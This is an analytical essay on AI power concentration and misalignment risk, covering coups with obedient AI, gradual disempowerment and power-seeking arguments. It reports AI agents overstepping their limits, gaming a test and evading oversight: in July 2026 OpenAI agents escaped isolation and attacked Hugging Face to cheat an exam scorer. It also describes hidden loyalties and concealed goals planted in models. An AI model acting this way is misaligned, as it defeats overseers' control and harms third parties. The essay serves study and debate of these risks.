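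The penalties went beyond the loss of a contract. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. In September Engadget described the company as having been "briefly banned". Anthropic signed the White House accord later that month and listed on the stock exchange in November.

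Anthropic therefore survived its refusal, though a smaller company might not have. But the refusal did not stop the military from obtaining AI. SpaceXAI reportedly agreed in February to let the military use its Grok models, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements in May. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted all lawful uses, so the strength of those limits depends largely on what the law forbids.

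Anthropic was in much the same position as a careful company in a commercial race. A company can keep its own product out of a use it considers wrong, but the state can turn to another supplier unless all capable suppliers refuse at once or the legislature forbids the use. The public did learn from the dispute which uses the Pentagon wanted to keep open, and might not have if Anthropic had quietly agreed.

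### Three risks of a race between states

A government also finds it hard to refuse when it fears another government. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that three risks could arise if the United States and China competed to build AI more capable than people.

At most one country can win an AI race, and the country that starts it may not be the winner. If an American government provoked China into competing harder, the United States could end up behind a rival that would otherwise have moved more slowly.

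Automation shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground might hand even nuclear decisions to machines. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating the decision to launch. Because each side would struggle to judge the other's AI capabilities, both might expect to win a war. A country might also attack before its rival's advantage became decisive, especially if it feared that AI could locate its missile submarines and leave it unable to retaliate.

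Rendall and his co-authors also give reasons to doubt that a country would attack first. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That complacency would make a preventive war less likely but would also make leaders careless about misaligned AI. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

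A race between states would increase the risk of losing control of AI by encouraging them to cut their precautions, as the teams in the race model do, and there is no world government to punish a state that did so. A race would also make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on safety.

Even careful states could cause a disaster if they disagree about what is safe, because the least cautious one decides for everybody. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose five states each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five avoid the error is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead.

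Past arms races offer some evidence about the first two risks, but the third, losing control of a superintelligence, has never happened. The third also depends on AI having misaligned goals as well as on rivalry, since a race to build AI that was easy to align would not end in loss of control. The first two could be catastrophic even if every system obeyed its government.

### Whether democracies should keep the lead

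In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues for staying ahead. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears around 2027. He would worry that this country might have hostile aims of its own, or that a dictator or a company might control it and use it to dominate the world. He would also worry that terrorists might hire its citizens, that it might cause mass unemployment, and that the speed of change might destabilise societies. He therefore takes seriously the dangers described by both the alignment view and the institutional view. He considers misalignment a real risk, but does not think anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable.

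In the January 2026 essay, Amodei describes the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying candidate for AI-enabled tyranny. He wants democracies to withhold advanced chips from the party and to use AI in their own defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and urges great caution about fully autonomous weapons. Weeks later, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

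He also argues that if chip controls delayed autocracies by a few years, democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued similarly in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States do extra alignment work at the critical moment.

Rendall and his co-authors reply to Aschenbrenner, but most of their objections also apply to Amodei. They point out that a lead makes nobody safer unless the leader uses it to work on safety, and the Trump administration, which wants "global AI dominance", has shown little concern about alignment. Officials have used the lead as a reason to continue development. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), when more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, people inside and outside the administration answered "What about China?" They believed the United States was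 about six months ahead. If the whole American industry paused for six weeks, as Anthropic did with its next model, it would lose nearly a quarter of that lead.

A second objection is that arming provokes the rival. In what international relations scholars call the *security dilemma*, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. It cites research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that traces the story of a race almost entirely to people and companies associated with the United States, including technology firms that benefit from the story. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But China might start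 racing if it believed that the United States already was.

This objection is weaker against chip controls than against an arms build-up, because controls can widen a country's lead without anyone there working faster or taking fewer precautions. But the controls can still backfire. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Chinese companies might buy the chips on the black market or put more effort into developing their own.

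Amodei's supporters can also say that public behaviour is poor evidence about a secretive government, and that China's intentions could change faster than the United States could rebuild a lead it had given up. These are reasons to keep some advantage, but they do not show how large it should be. A government that treats any loss of its lead as unacceptable can never slow down to work on safety, which is what Amodei says the lead is for.

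## How obedient AI could concentrate power

Rulers and owners have always needed other people. A general needs soldiers, a factory owner needs workers, and even a dictator needs police officers. Because these people can refuse, they have been able to bargain for wages, rights and votes. AI that does whatever its owner says could end the need for them and so weaken their bargaining power, a danger that perfect intent alignment would make worse.

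People have sometimes changed history by refusing orders. In August 1991, Communist hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. In October 1973, President Nixon's attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but the outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency ten months later.

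If AI replaced the people who can refuse orders, someone could use it to seize power. People could also lose influence over the economy, the state and culture little by little as AI took over their roles, without anyone planning it. Researchers call this *gradual disempowerment*. Either process could lead to *power concentration*, in which a few people or organisations gain control that others can no longer check.

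### Seizing power with loyal machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and the plotters rarely needed a whole army. In 1967, for example, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Mature democracies have seldom had coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

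The paper is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors thought this would take abilities far beyond those of existing systems. AI has become better at hacking since then, as the break-ins of 2026 showed, but no country has an army of robots.

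If a country did build a robot army, the robots might obey a single leader. In one of the paper's scenarios, a government rushes to replace its soldiers with machines because it fears falling behind a rival. The designers train the machines to obey both the law and the head of state, who is formally commander-in-chief, but don't specify which takes priority. If he later gives an illegal order, some of the machines will carry it out, and the human soldiers who could have refused will already have been replaced.

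Copies of one AI system would also tend to make the same choice. Suppose a plot needs ten military units, and each human commander has an independent 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If copies of one system control all ten units instead, and there is a 50% chance that the system accepts the plotter's legal excuse, the chance that all ten obey is 50%. Real commanders influence one another, so one in a thousand is too low, but the plotter would still have to win over several people instead of one system. But if the system reliably obeyed the law, every unit would refuse.

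A hidden loyalty would be harder to prevent. An AI system could appear to serve an army while secretly serving someone else, such as the head of the company that built it. Today an executive who wanted this would need help from engineers, any of whom could expose him. Once AI systems do the engineering, he could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation of AI. Each generation would then build it into the next, including the systems an army eventually bought.

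Researchers have already trained models to conceal their goals, though only crudely. In one exercise that Davidson and colleagues describe, teams that could study a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team without that access did not. Outsiders may be able to detect hidden loyalties, but only if the developer lets them study the training data.

Powerful institutions also keep one another in check as long as none is much stronger than the rest. A small group with exclusive access to the best AI could escape this check. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI does all AI research, software improvements would bring as much progress in four months as in three recent years. That is roughly the difference between GPT-2, an early language model, and ChatGPT. A company that kept its best system to itself for four months could be that far ahead of everyone else. The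 company's chief executive might demand unrestricted use of the system to save time, and a president might demand it for national security.

These dangers can combine. In another scenario, most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser. Coup plotters hack it to tell every officer at once that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded. Coups often succeed because they look inevitable, and an officer who believed the message would see no point in resisting alone.

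### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before AI can give plotters much help. These are their main proposals.

| Danger | What developers could do | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | Train systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. | Divide command of military AI, so that no single person controls enough of it for a coup. |
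| Hidden loyalties | Let auditors study models and their training data, and protect the systems even from senior executives. | Buy military AI from several independent developers. |
| Exclusive access | Disclose what internal systems can do, and share their abilities with more people. | Avoid merging AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. |

A leader who wanted power could try to remove these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that some would be hard for one person to remove, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company. They also suspect that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even modest obstacles could prevent most attempts.

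In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon turned to another supplier when the company would not drop its limits, which gives some reason to doubt the point about contracts. Buying from several developers makes it harder for one of them to plant a hidden loyalty throughout an army, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace a developer that refuses a request.

Armed forces now design their AI to follow instructions and leave its human operators responsible for obeying the law. To stop a coup, a military robot trained to follow the law itself would sometimes have to disobey its commander-in-chief, even if he insisted that his order was legal. Commanders may not trust a machine with that decision, and a plotter could lie to it about what was happening. Protection against this institutional danger therefore depends partly on technical alignment work, because developers would have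 to build AI that disobeys only when it should.

Davidson and colleagues think the danger exists whether or not developers solve alignment, since a plotter might rely on AI that only pretends to be loyal and later takes power for itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* thinks a coup attempt would make such an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it.

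### Losing influence with nobody planning it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems cannot work without people. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because these systems have always depended on people.

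A cup of coffee reaches a customer because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and the customer can usually pay for it because she earns wages too. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff, or whose managers insisted on checking every decision, would lose business to companies that did not.

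At first, people might grow richer while their share of all spending fell. They might own stock or receive payments from the state, but AI systems would increasingly decide what to produce. Later, people could struggle to afford necessities. If a data centre can earn $1 from a unit of electricity and a household can pay only 20 cents for it, the power company will prefer to supply the data centre.

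States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that automated these roles could gain an advantage over its rivals, so even a government that wanted to keep people in charge might feel it had to automate them. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted the laws, explained them to ministers and carried them out. Citizens might need AI's help to understand the rules that applied to them.

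The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limits how harmful they can be. For example, a cult that kills all its members dies out. AI that writes, selects and passes on ideas could remove this limit.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a pattern of behaviour spreading from one AI to another through public writing. In 2023, some users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered a moody and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their writing became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. However, people did much of the spreading, and the harm was small.

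These systems can check one another, as when a government regulates companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on one another can also spread harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. An AI company could do the same, and each rule it weakened would bring in more profit to spend on the next campaign.

Even a good remedy for one problem can create another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government replaces the lost wages with monthly payments. The payments solve the immediate problem, but people now depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or taxes. If citizens also give the government power over AI-made media to protect themselves from manipulation, it gains influence over what they believe.

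Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction, since people need a lot of land and energy and might lose the power to claim them. This is the most speculative step, because a much richer economy could feed everyone if anyone with influence still wanted it to. But if people permanently lost their influence, that could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody went hungry.

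### When a state stops needing wages

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the point about taxes in The Intelligence Curse, an essay series that compares AI with oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the *resource curse*. Drago and Laine attribute much of this to incentives. A government funded by taxes has a reason to build schools and fair courts, because skilled workers and secure businesses pay more tax, while one funded by oil has less reason to invest in anything beyond getting the oil to port. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because it could replace the oil workers too and would never run out.

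A hypothetical country has a million workers who earn $50,000 each. The government takes 30% of wages and 20% of the profits from AI. Then AI takes over most of the work, so wages fall by 90% and AI profits rise fifteenfold. Both before and after this change, the government could spend $1 billion a year on better schools that would raise wages by 10%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | $50 billion | $5 billion |
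| Tax from wages | $15 billion | $1.5 billion |
| AI profits | $5 billion | $75 billion |
| Tax from AI profits | $1 billion | $15 billion |
| Total revenue | $16 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Extra tax from better schools | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| Wage tax lost if everyone strikes for a month | $1.25 billion | $125 million |

Before the change, a government that cared only about revenue would pay for the schools, because it would gain $500 million a year. After the change, it would lose $850 million a year by paying for them. It would do better to spend the $1 billion on power stations if they raised AI profits by 10%, since that would bring in $1.5 billion. It would also have less reason to fear a strike, which would cost it less than 1% of its annual revenue instead of nearly 8%.

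But the government's total revenue has risen slightly, so it can still afford the schools. It no longer has a financial reason to build them and needs another one, such as winning votes, fear of revolt or concern for its citizens.

Oil states show how much these other reasons matter. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's small circle kept the oil wealth. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threat of revolt, which led some rulers, including Oman's, to win support by providing public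 services.

Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would restrain a ruler with advanced AI, because he could detect plots early and use drones against armed uprisings. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic avoided the harm. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and is still one of the world's most successful democracies.

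This evidence is more hopeful than the word "curse" implies, at least for countries that are already democratic when AI replaces their workers. But oil is an imperfect guide, because it changed who paid for Norway's government without replacing the country's teachers, police and soldiers, and AI might replace all of them. *The Intelligence Curse*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a proposed remedy that includes developing technology to keep people economically relevant.

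### Living on what AI companies provide

Butterick applies the comparison with oil to the United States. In 2023, he writes, the federal government got 48% of its revenue from income taxes and 36% from payroll taxes. If AI put 30% of workers out of a job, revenue would fall just as more people needed help. (Some income tax falls on investments rather than wages, so the government depends on work a little less than these figures suggest.)

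An example from the political theorist Langdon Winner shows how a machine that works well can shift power. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of California, Davis developed a mechanical tomato harvester. It was very productive but expensive, so small growers could not compete. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. Nobody misused the harvester, and a better one might have driven small growers out even faster.

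Butterick accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI will make people better off materially, but he expects AI companies to provide many of the benefits themselves, as employers once did in company towns. This would change people's rights, because the First Amendment to the US constitution prevents the government from stopping someone's unemployment payments for criticising it, while a company can write a contract that lets it cut off its critics. People who relied on AI companies for food or health care might also side with them against a government trying to regulate them.

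Butterick gives little evidence for this prediction. He dismisses the alternative, in which the government taxes AI companies heavily and pays for the benefits, because he finds it "inconceivable" that the companies would consent. Governments can tax companies without their consent, though companies can lobby against a tax or move abroad.

His example of a democracy that succumbed to the resource curse is Venezuela, which was stable and democratic from 1958 until the 1990s. Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, used oil money to pay for popular programmes while he weakened the courts and ended term limits. Venezuela had also exported oil throughout its democratic decades, so oil cannot be the whole explanation. But the case does show that a leader can use wealth from a single source to make people accept losing their checks on him.

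All these arguments assume that AI will be good enough to replace people. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the industry gains power "whether or not the technology even works well". Cloud computing companies earn money from AI developers even if the developers fail, and will keep their data centres if the AI boom ends. Employers can use the promise of AI to devalue their workers' skills, and governments can use it to justify cuts. New York City spent millions of dollars on AI for MyCity, a project that the institute considers flawed and of no real benefit to the public.

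Bad software can also give an organisation power over individuals. If a welfare office's program wrongly refuses someone's claim, the office saves money and she goes without benefits she is entitled to. She may not know that a program made the decision, and the staff may be unable to explain it.

*Artificial Power* is less convincing about the industry's finances. It said in 2025 that no profitable uses of AI were on the horizon, but investors bought heavily into Anthropic when it listed in November 2026. Those investors could be wrong, and the institute calls the boom a bubble.

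The claim that AI need not work well to cause harm makes the institutional view less dependent on forecasts, because it concerns harms people can observe now. But the danger it describes is smaller than a coup or gradual disempowerment. As long as AI works badly, employers and governments still need people, who can strike, resign or refuse.

### What could keep people in charge

If AI left most people without wages, shops, airlines and film studios would lose their customers. Drago and Laine reply that production could serve the remaining owners instead. States could buy weapons, companies could trade with one another, and a billionaire could try to colonise Mars. Such an economy is possible, but many of today's largest companies would shrink as it developed. They would therefore have a reason to support payments to the public, even if each also wanted to replace its own staff.

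People might also notice what was happening and stop it. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios described by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by causing a recession that left AI companies short of money, or by bringing a government to power that restricted them. Butterick quotes a technology executive who considers political unrest the biggest challenge to AI in the United States, because nobody will make money "when the country blows up".

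Kulveit and colleagues expect people to notice the problem too late or fail to coordinate, because each change looks useful to the person making it. Their paper includes a simplified model, inspired by earlier economic research, in which wages rise for years as automation spreads and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. Falling wages, the most familiar warning sign, would therefore appear only near the end. The researchers want governments to track other measures, such as AI's share of national output and how many major corporate decisions AI makes.

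But voters would still have the law and the power to tax. In the imaginary country, workers lose $31.5 billion a year in take-home pay. The government could replace all of it by raising the tax on AI profits from 20% to 62%, if the companies stayed and kept earning as much. Democracies already support many people who do not work. For example, governments protect pensions, partly because retired people vote.

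That comparison is encouraging but incomplete. Retired people live among workers who expect to grow old and whose labour the state still needs, and no democracy has had an electorate made up almost entirely of pensioners. A high tax in one country could also drive AI companies to another. And a vote matters only if officials carry out the result. If AI loyal to the president ran the police and counted the ballots, a coup would be easier in an economy that no longer needed workers, as Davidson and colleagues warn when they apply the resource curse to AI.

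Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would look after each person's interests and keep up with an automated economy. Some critics think gradual disempowerment presupposes misaligned AI, because AI that truly served its user would presumably warn her if she was about to lose her influence. But a warning may not be enough. A shop owner's assistant could truthfully tell him that everyone will be worse off if all shops dismiss their staff, and that he will go bankrupt if he alone keeps his.

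AI delegates would be more useful if they could negotiate a binding agreement among all the shops. They might not serve ordinary people as well as rich ones, who could pay for more capable delegates. The company that built the delegates could also give them a hidden loyalty. A delegate the user owned would be a better safeguard than one she rented from a company by the month.

Competition between AI owners is a good defence against a coup, because a plotter would face rivals with equally capable AI. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to fall as costs rise, but they acknowledge evidence against this. In the data they cite, only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Later developers can also match an older model with far less computing power.

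The same competition drives gradual disempowerment, because a company or state that keeps people in their jobs risks losing to one that replaces them. The owners could slow this if they all agreed to keep people in important roles. But owners who could coordinate that closely might also coordinate against everyone else, so the public would need some power over the agreement.

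## The case that misaligned goals are the greater danger

A dictator's robot army is dangerous because it obeys him. People who hold the alignment view worry more about AI that obeys nobody.

Joe Carlsmith set out their argument step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He relied less than some earlier writers on the idea that AI will improve explosively or that one system will come to dominate the world. Bostrom had given an older version, with many hedges. Yudkowsky and Soares gave the bluntest one in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The versions differ in detail but share five premises:

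1. Developers will build AI agents that pursue long-range goals.
2. Training does not reliably determine which goals those are.
3. Many different goals give an agent reasons to gain power and resist correction.
4. Such agents could prevail over human institutions.
5. Humanity's loss would be permanent.

### Agents that pursue long-range goals

A company will pay more for software that can run a project for a month than for software that answers questions about it, because running the project replaces a month of somebody's work. This gives developers a strong reason to build agents. An agent that works for a month has to plan ahead and get around obstacles, which can include people who interfere with its plan.

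Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the main case against this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it.

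But slow adoption would only delay dangerous agents, and AI developers can use agents themselves long before hospitals or banks do. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments, and many ran for several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. A plan to take over the world would probably still need far longer than a few days.

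In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks why clever technology should want anything when most technology does its job without wanting anything. But a system can have a goal without having a mind, and a chess program that wants nothing still blocks most attempts to stop it from winning.

### Goals that nobody chose

Developers shape a modern AI system's goals by rewarding some behaviour during training, rather than by programming the goals directly. The training process adjusts the system's weights until it earns more reward. Several different goals could produce the same rewarded behaviour, so developers cannot tell from success in training which one the system has learned.

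In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes two ways an AI system's goals can become misaligned, though he doubts that either will lead to catastrophe. In *reward misspecification*, the developer rewards the wrong thing. One experimental agent was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right, but the system learns a goal that only happened to match it during training. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to treat the keys as valuable in themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

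Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Evolution favoured people who had many children, and it produced people who like sweet food and sex and who later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Somebody who knew only what evolution had favoured could hardly have predicted either invention.

Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misalignment but doubts that it will be severe enough to lead to the disempowerment of humanity. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires an AI that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or that values another goal so highly that it would disempower humanity to achieve it. The bucket and keys examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models have learned from text about almost everything people know, including morality.

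The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave every living person tumours so that it could test its drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do the same if it were a superintelligence with that sole aim. It answered that it would not, because the purpose of a cure was to save lives and relieve suffering.

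This shows that the model can give the right answer when asked, but not what a model will do when following a rule would keep it from succeeding. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking another company's computers was outside their task, and then joined the attack. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, because the agents evidently recognised the limit and crossed it. It is a much weaker answer to his point about degree, since breaking into a company's computers to pass a test is far less extreme than accepting the end of humanity.

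Proponents add that an AI with dangerous goals would have a reason to give reassuring answers. This is a good argument against relying on interviews with models, but it isn't evidence that the dangerous goals exist, because it could be used to dismiss any reassuring answer.

### Why very different goals could lead to the same conflict

Bostrom's argument for the third premise has two parts. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not share human values. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that, whatever its final goal, an agent is usually more likely to achieve it if the agent survives, keeps the same goal, improves its own abilities and acquires resources. This would put people in danger, because they might switch the agent off and because they use land, energy and materials that it could use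 for something else.

A machine has to survive to achieve its goal. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a machine that only fetches coffee needs to survive only until it has delivered the cup. The danger comes from goals with a much wider scope, such as maximising a company's profits for ever.

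Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of the claim mathematically in 2021. In a simplified example, an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose one of three others. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the best outcome requires staying on. If every ranking is equally likely, the AI has a 75% chance of preferring to stay on, although nobody gave it a wish to survive.

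The theorem itself is more general. If one choice leaves open a separate counterpart to each future that another leaves open, and perhaps other futures too, then shuffling the rewards among the outcomes will favour the first choice at least as often as the second. Turner and his co-authors conjectured that capable agents would therefore tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

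Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Developers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the AI only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If there are ten such states in the example above, the best of the 13 outcomes has a 77% chance of being in Dreamland. So if counting options is a good way to predict behaviour, developers can make AI safe by adding pointless options. A clever AI would presumably notice that the ten states are much alike and value them about equally. But then we can't predict what the AI will do from the number of options, and the result about switching it off is undermined too.

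The theorem also concerns all the goals an AI might have had, while developers train it towards particular ones, so we can infer little from the theorem about how a trained AI will behave. There is some evidence from trained systems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 experiment in which the language models that took the most power-seeking actions were those trained to maximise their reward in a game. Games often reward players for gaining power, though, so this may show only that the models learned to play well.

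A third objection is that an agent may not try to get something just because it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow similarly argues that becoming a billionaire would help him but is not worth the time and the risk of failure.

Gallow then grants Bostrom's assumption that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices would become more likely than chance. He finds that the AI would lean towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. He finds no general lean towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For example, an AI whose only goal was to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be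 irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence will probably cause a catastrophe.

Even an AI that sought power might not seek all of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation states, which seek power but do not usually destroy every rival, partly because they may care at least a little about their rivals' people.

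These objections defeat the claim that almost any goal leads to a takeover, but a narrower claim survives them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also treats the question formally and finds some truth in instrumental convergence, though it may predict little unless one knows something about the agent's goals. It predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. One reason most people never try to rule the world is that they would fail, but a superintelligence might succeed.

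Gallow anticipates this reply. He argues that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says that power would cost a superintelligence little is assuming something about its desires. He is right about costs such as guilt, but the risk of failure is different, because a more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants. If that risk disappears, only what the agent cares about can restrain it, as with Thorstad and the bank. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the second. If training gives an AI even a moderate concern for people, it might leave them alone, but without that concern it would have no reason to.

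### Whether AI could defeat human institutions

A beginner who plays against a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would be in that position against a superintelligence, so they do not consider it a weakness in their argument that nobody can say exactly how it would win. Carlsmith's list of the abilities it would need, reproduced in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), includes scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

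Narayanan and Kapoor object to equating intelligence with power. Chess players start with equal pieces, but an AI system starts with whatever access people give it, and its opponents have armies, money, laws and AI systems of their own. They want to keep AI's power limited through ordinary engineering, such as narrow permissions, audits, constant monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They also expect that an AI will have to perform well on minor tasks before people trust it with important ones. A machine that took orders as literally as the cancer researcher in Russell's example would fail at those minor tasks long before it was put in charge of a hospital.

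Such trials would catch a clumsy system but would be less likely to catch a scheming one, because it would behave well until it had enough power to stop doing so. Permissions can also fail. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate.

So far, though, people have contained the AI agents they have caught misbehaving. Hugging Face locked out the agents that attacked it, and a volunteer who maintained open-source software refused malicious code that another agent had sent him. These cases are evidence that ordinary defences work against existing systems, but weaker evidence that they would work against superintelligence, since defences that stop weak systems may fail against stronger ones. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that institutions might hand over control without a fight.

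### Why the loss might be permanent

People have recovered from terrible governments partly because rulers have human limits, including mortality. Stalin died in March 1953, and within a month his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. People who consider misaligned AI the greater danger do so largely because a superintelligence might have none of a tyrant's limits. This argument is weaker when the tyrant has obedient AI, which could remove some of those limits.

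| Limit | Ordinary tyrant | Tyrant with obedient AI | Misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | He dies, and his successors may change course. | He dies, but his AI might go on enforcing his orders. | It need not age or die, and it can copy itself. |
| Helpers | He needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse. | He might need very few people. | It needs people only until machines can do their work. |
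| Subjects | He wants living people to rule. | He still wants them. | It may have no use for people at all. |

Obedient AI would narrow the first two differences, which leaves the last row as the clearest one. Even a cruel ruler usually wants his subjects alive, whereas an AI that did not care about people might let them die as a side effect of pursuing something else. This supports the claim that misaligned goals have the worse worst case, but it doesn't show how likely that case is. A ruler who wants living subjects can also kill them by mistake, for instance in a nuclear war.

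An AI would rule permanently only if its goals never changed, so it matters whether it would protect them. Gallow's results suggest that it would lean towards doing so. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an AI regime might soften over time, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin, though this would help only if people were still alive.

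Billions of people would lose their lives if humanity ended, whatever succeeded it. Some philosophers still deny that this would be a catastrophe, and Thorstad mentions the view that humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous. But successors with random goals might not be wise in any sense that people could recognise.

### Seven hundred agents and an imaginary examiner

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the largest known case of AI agents acting together against their developer's instructions. Three investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying it.

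OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible because the weakness cannot be used as the exercise requires. About 1,200 agents found one another, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most or all of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without its usual filters against hacking.

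The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. They had found a forbidden way to work out the answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained that way. They hoped to learn more about the scorer from Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed.

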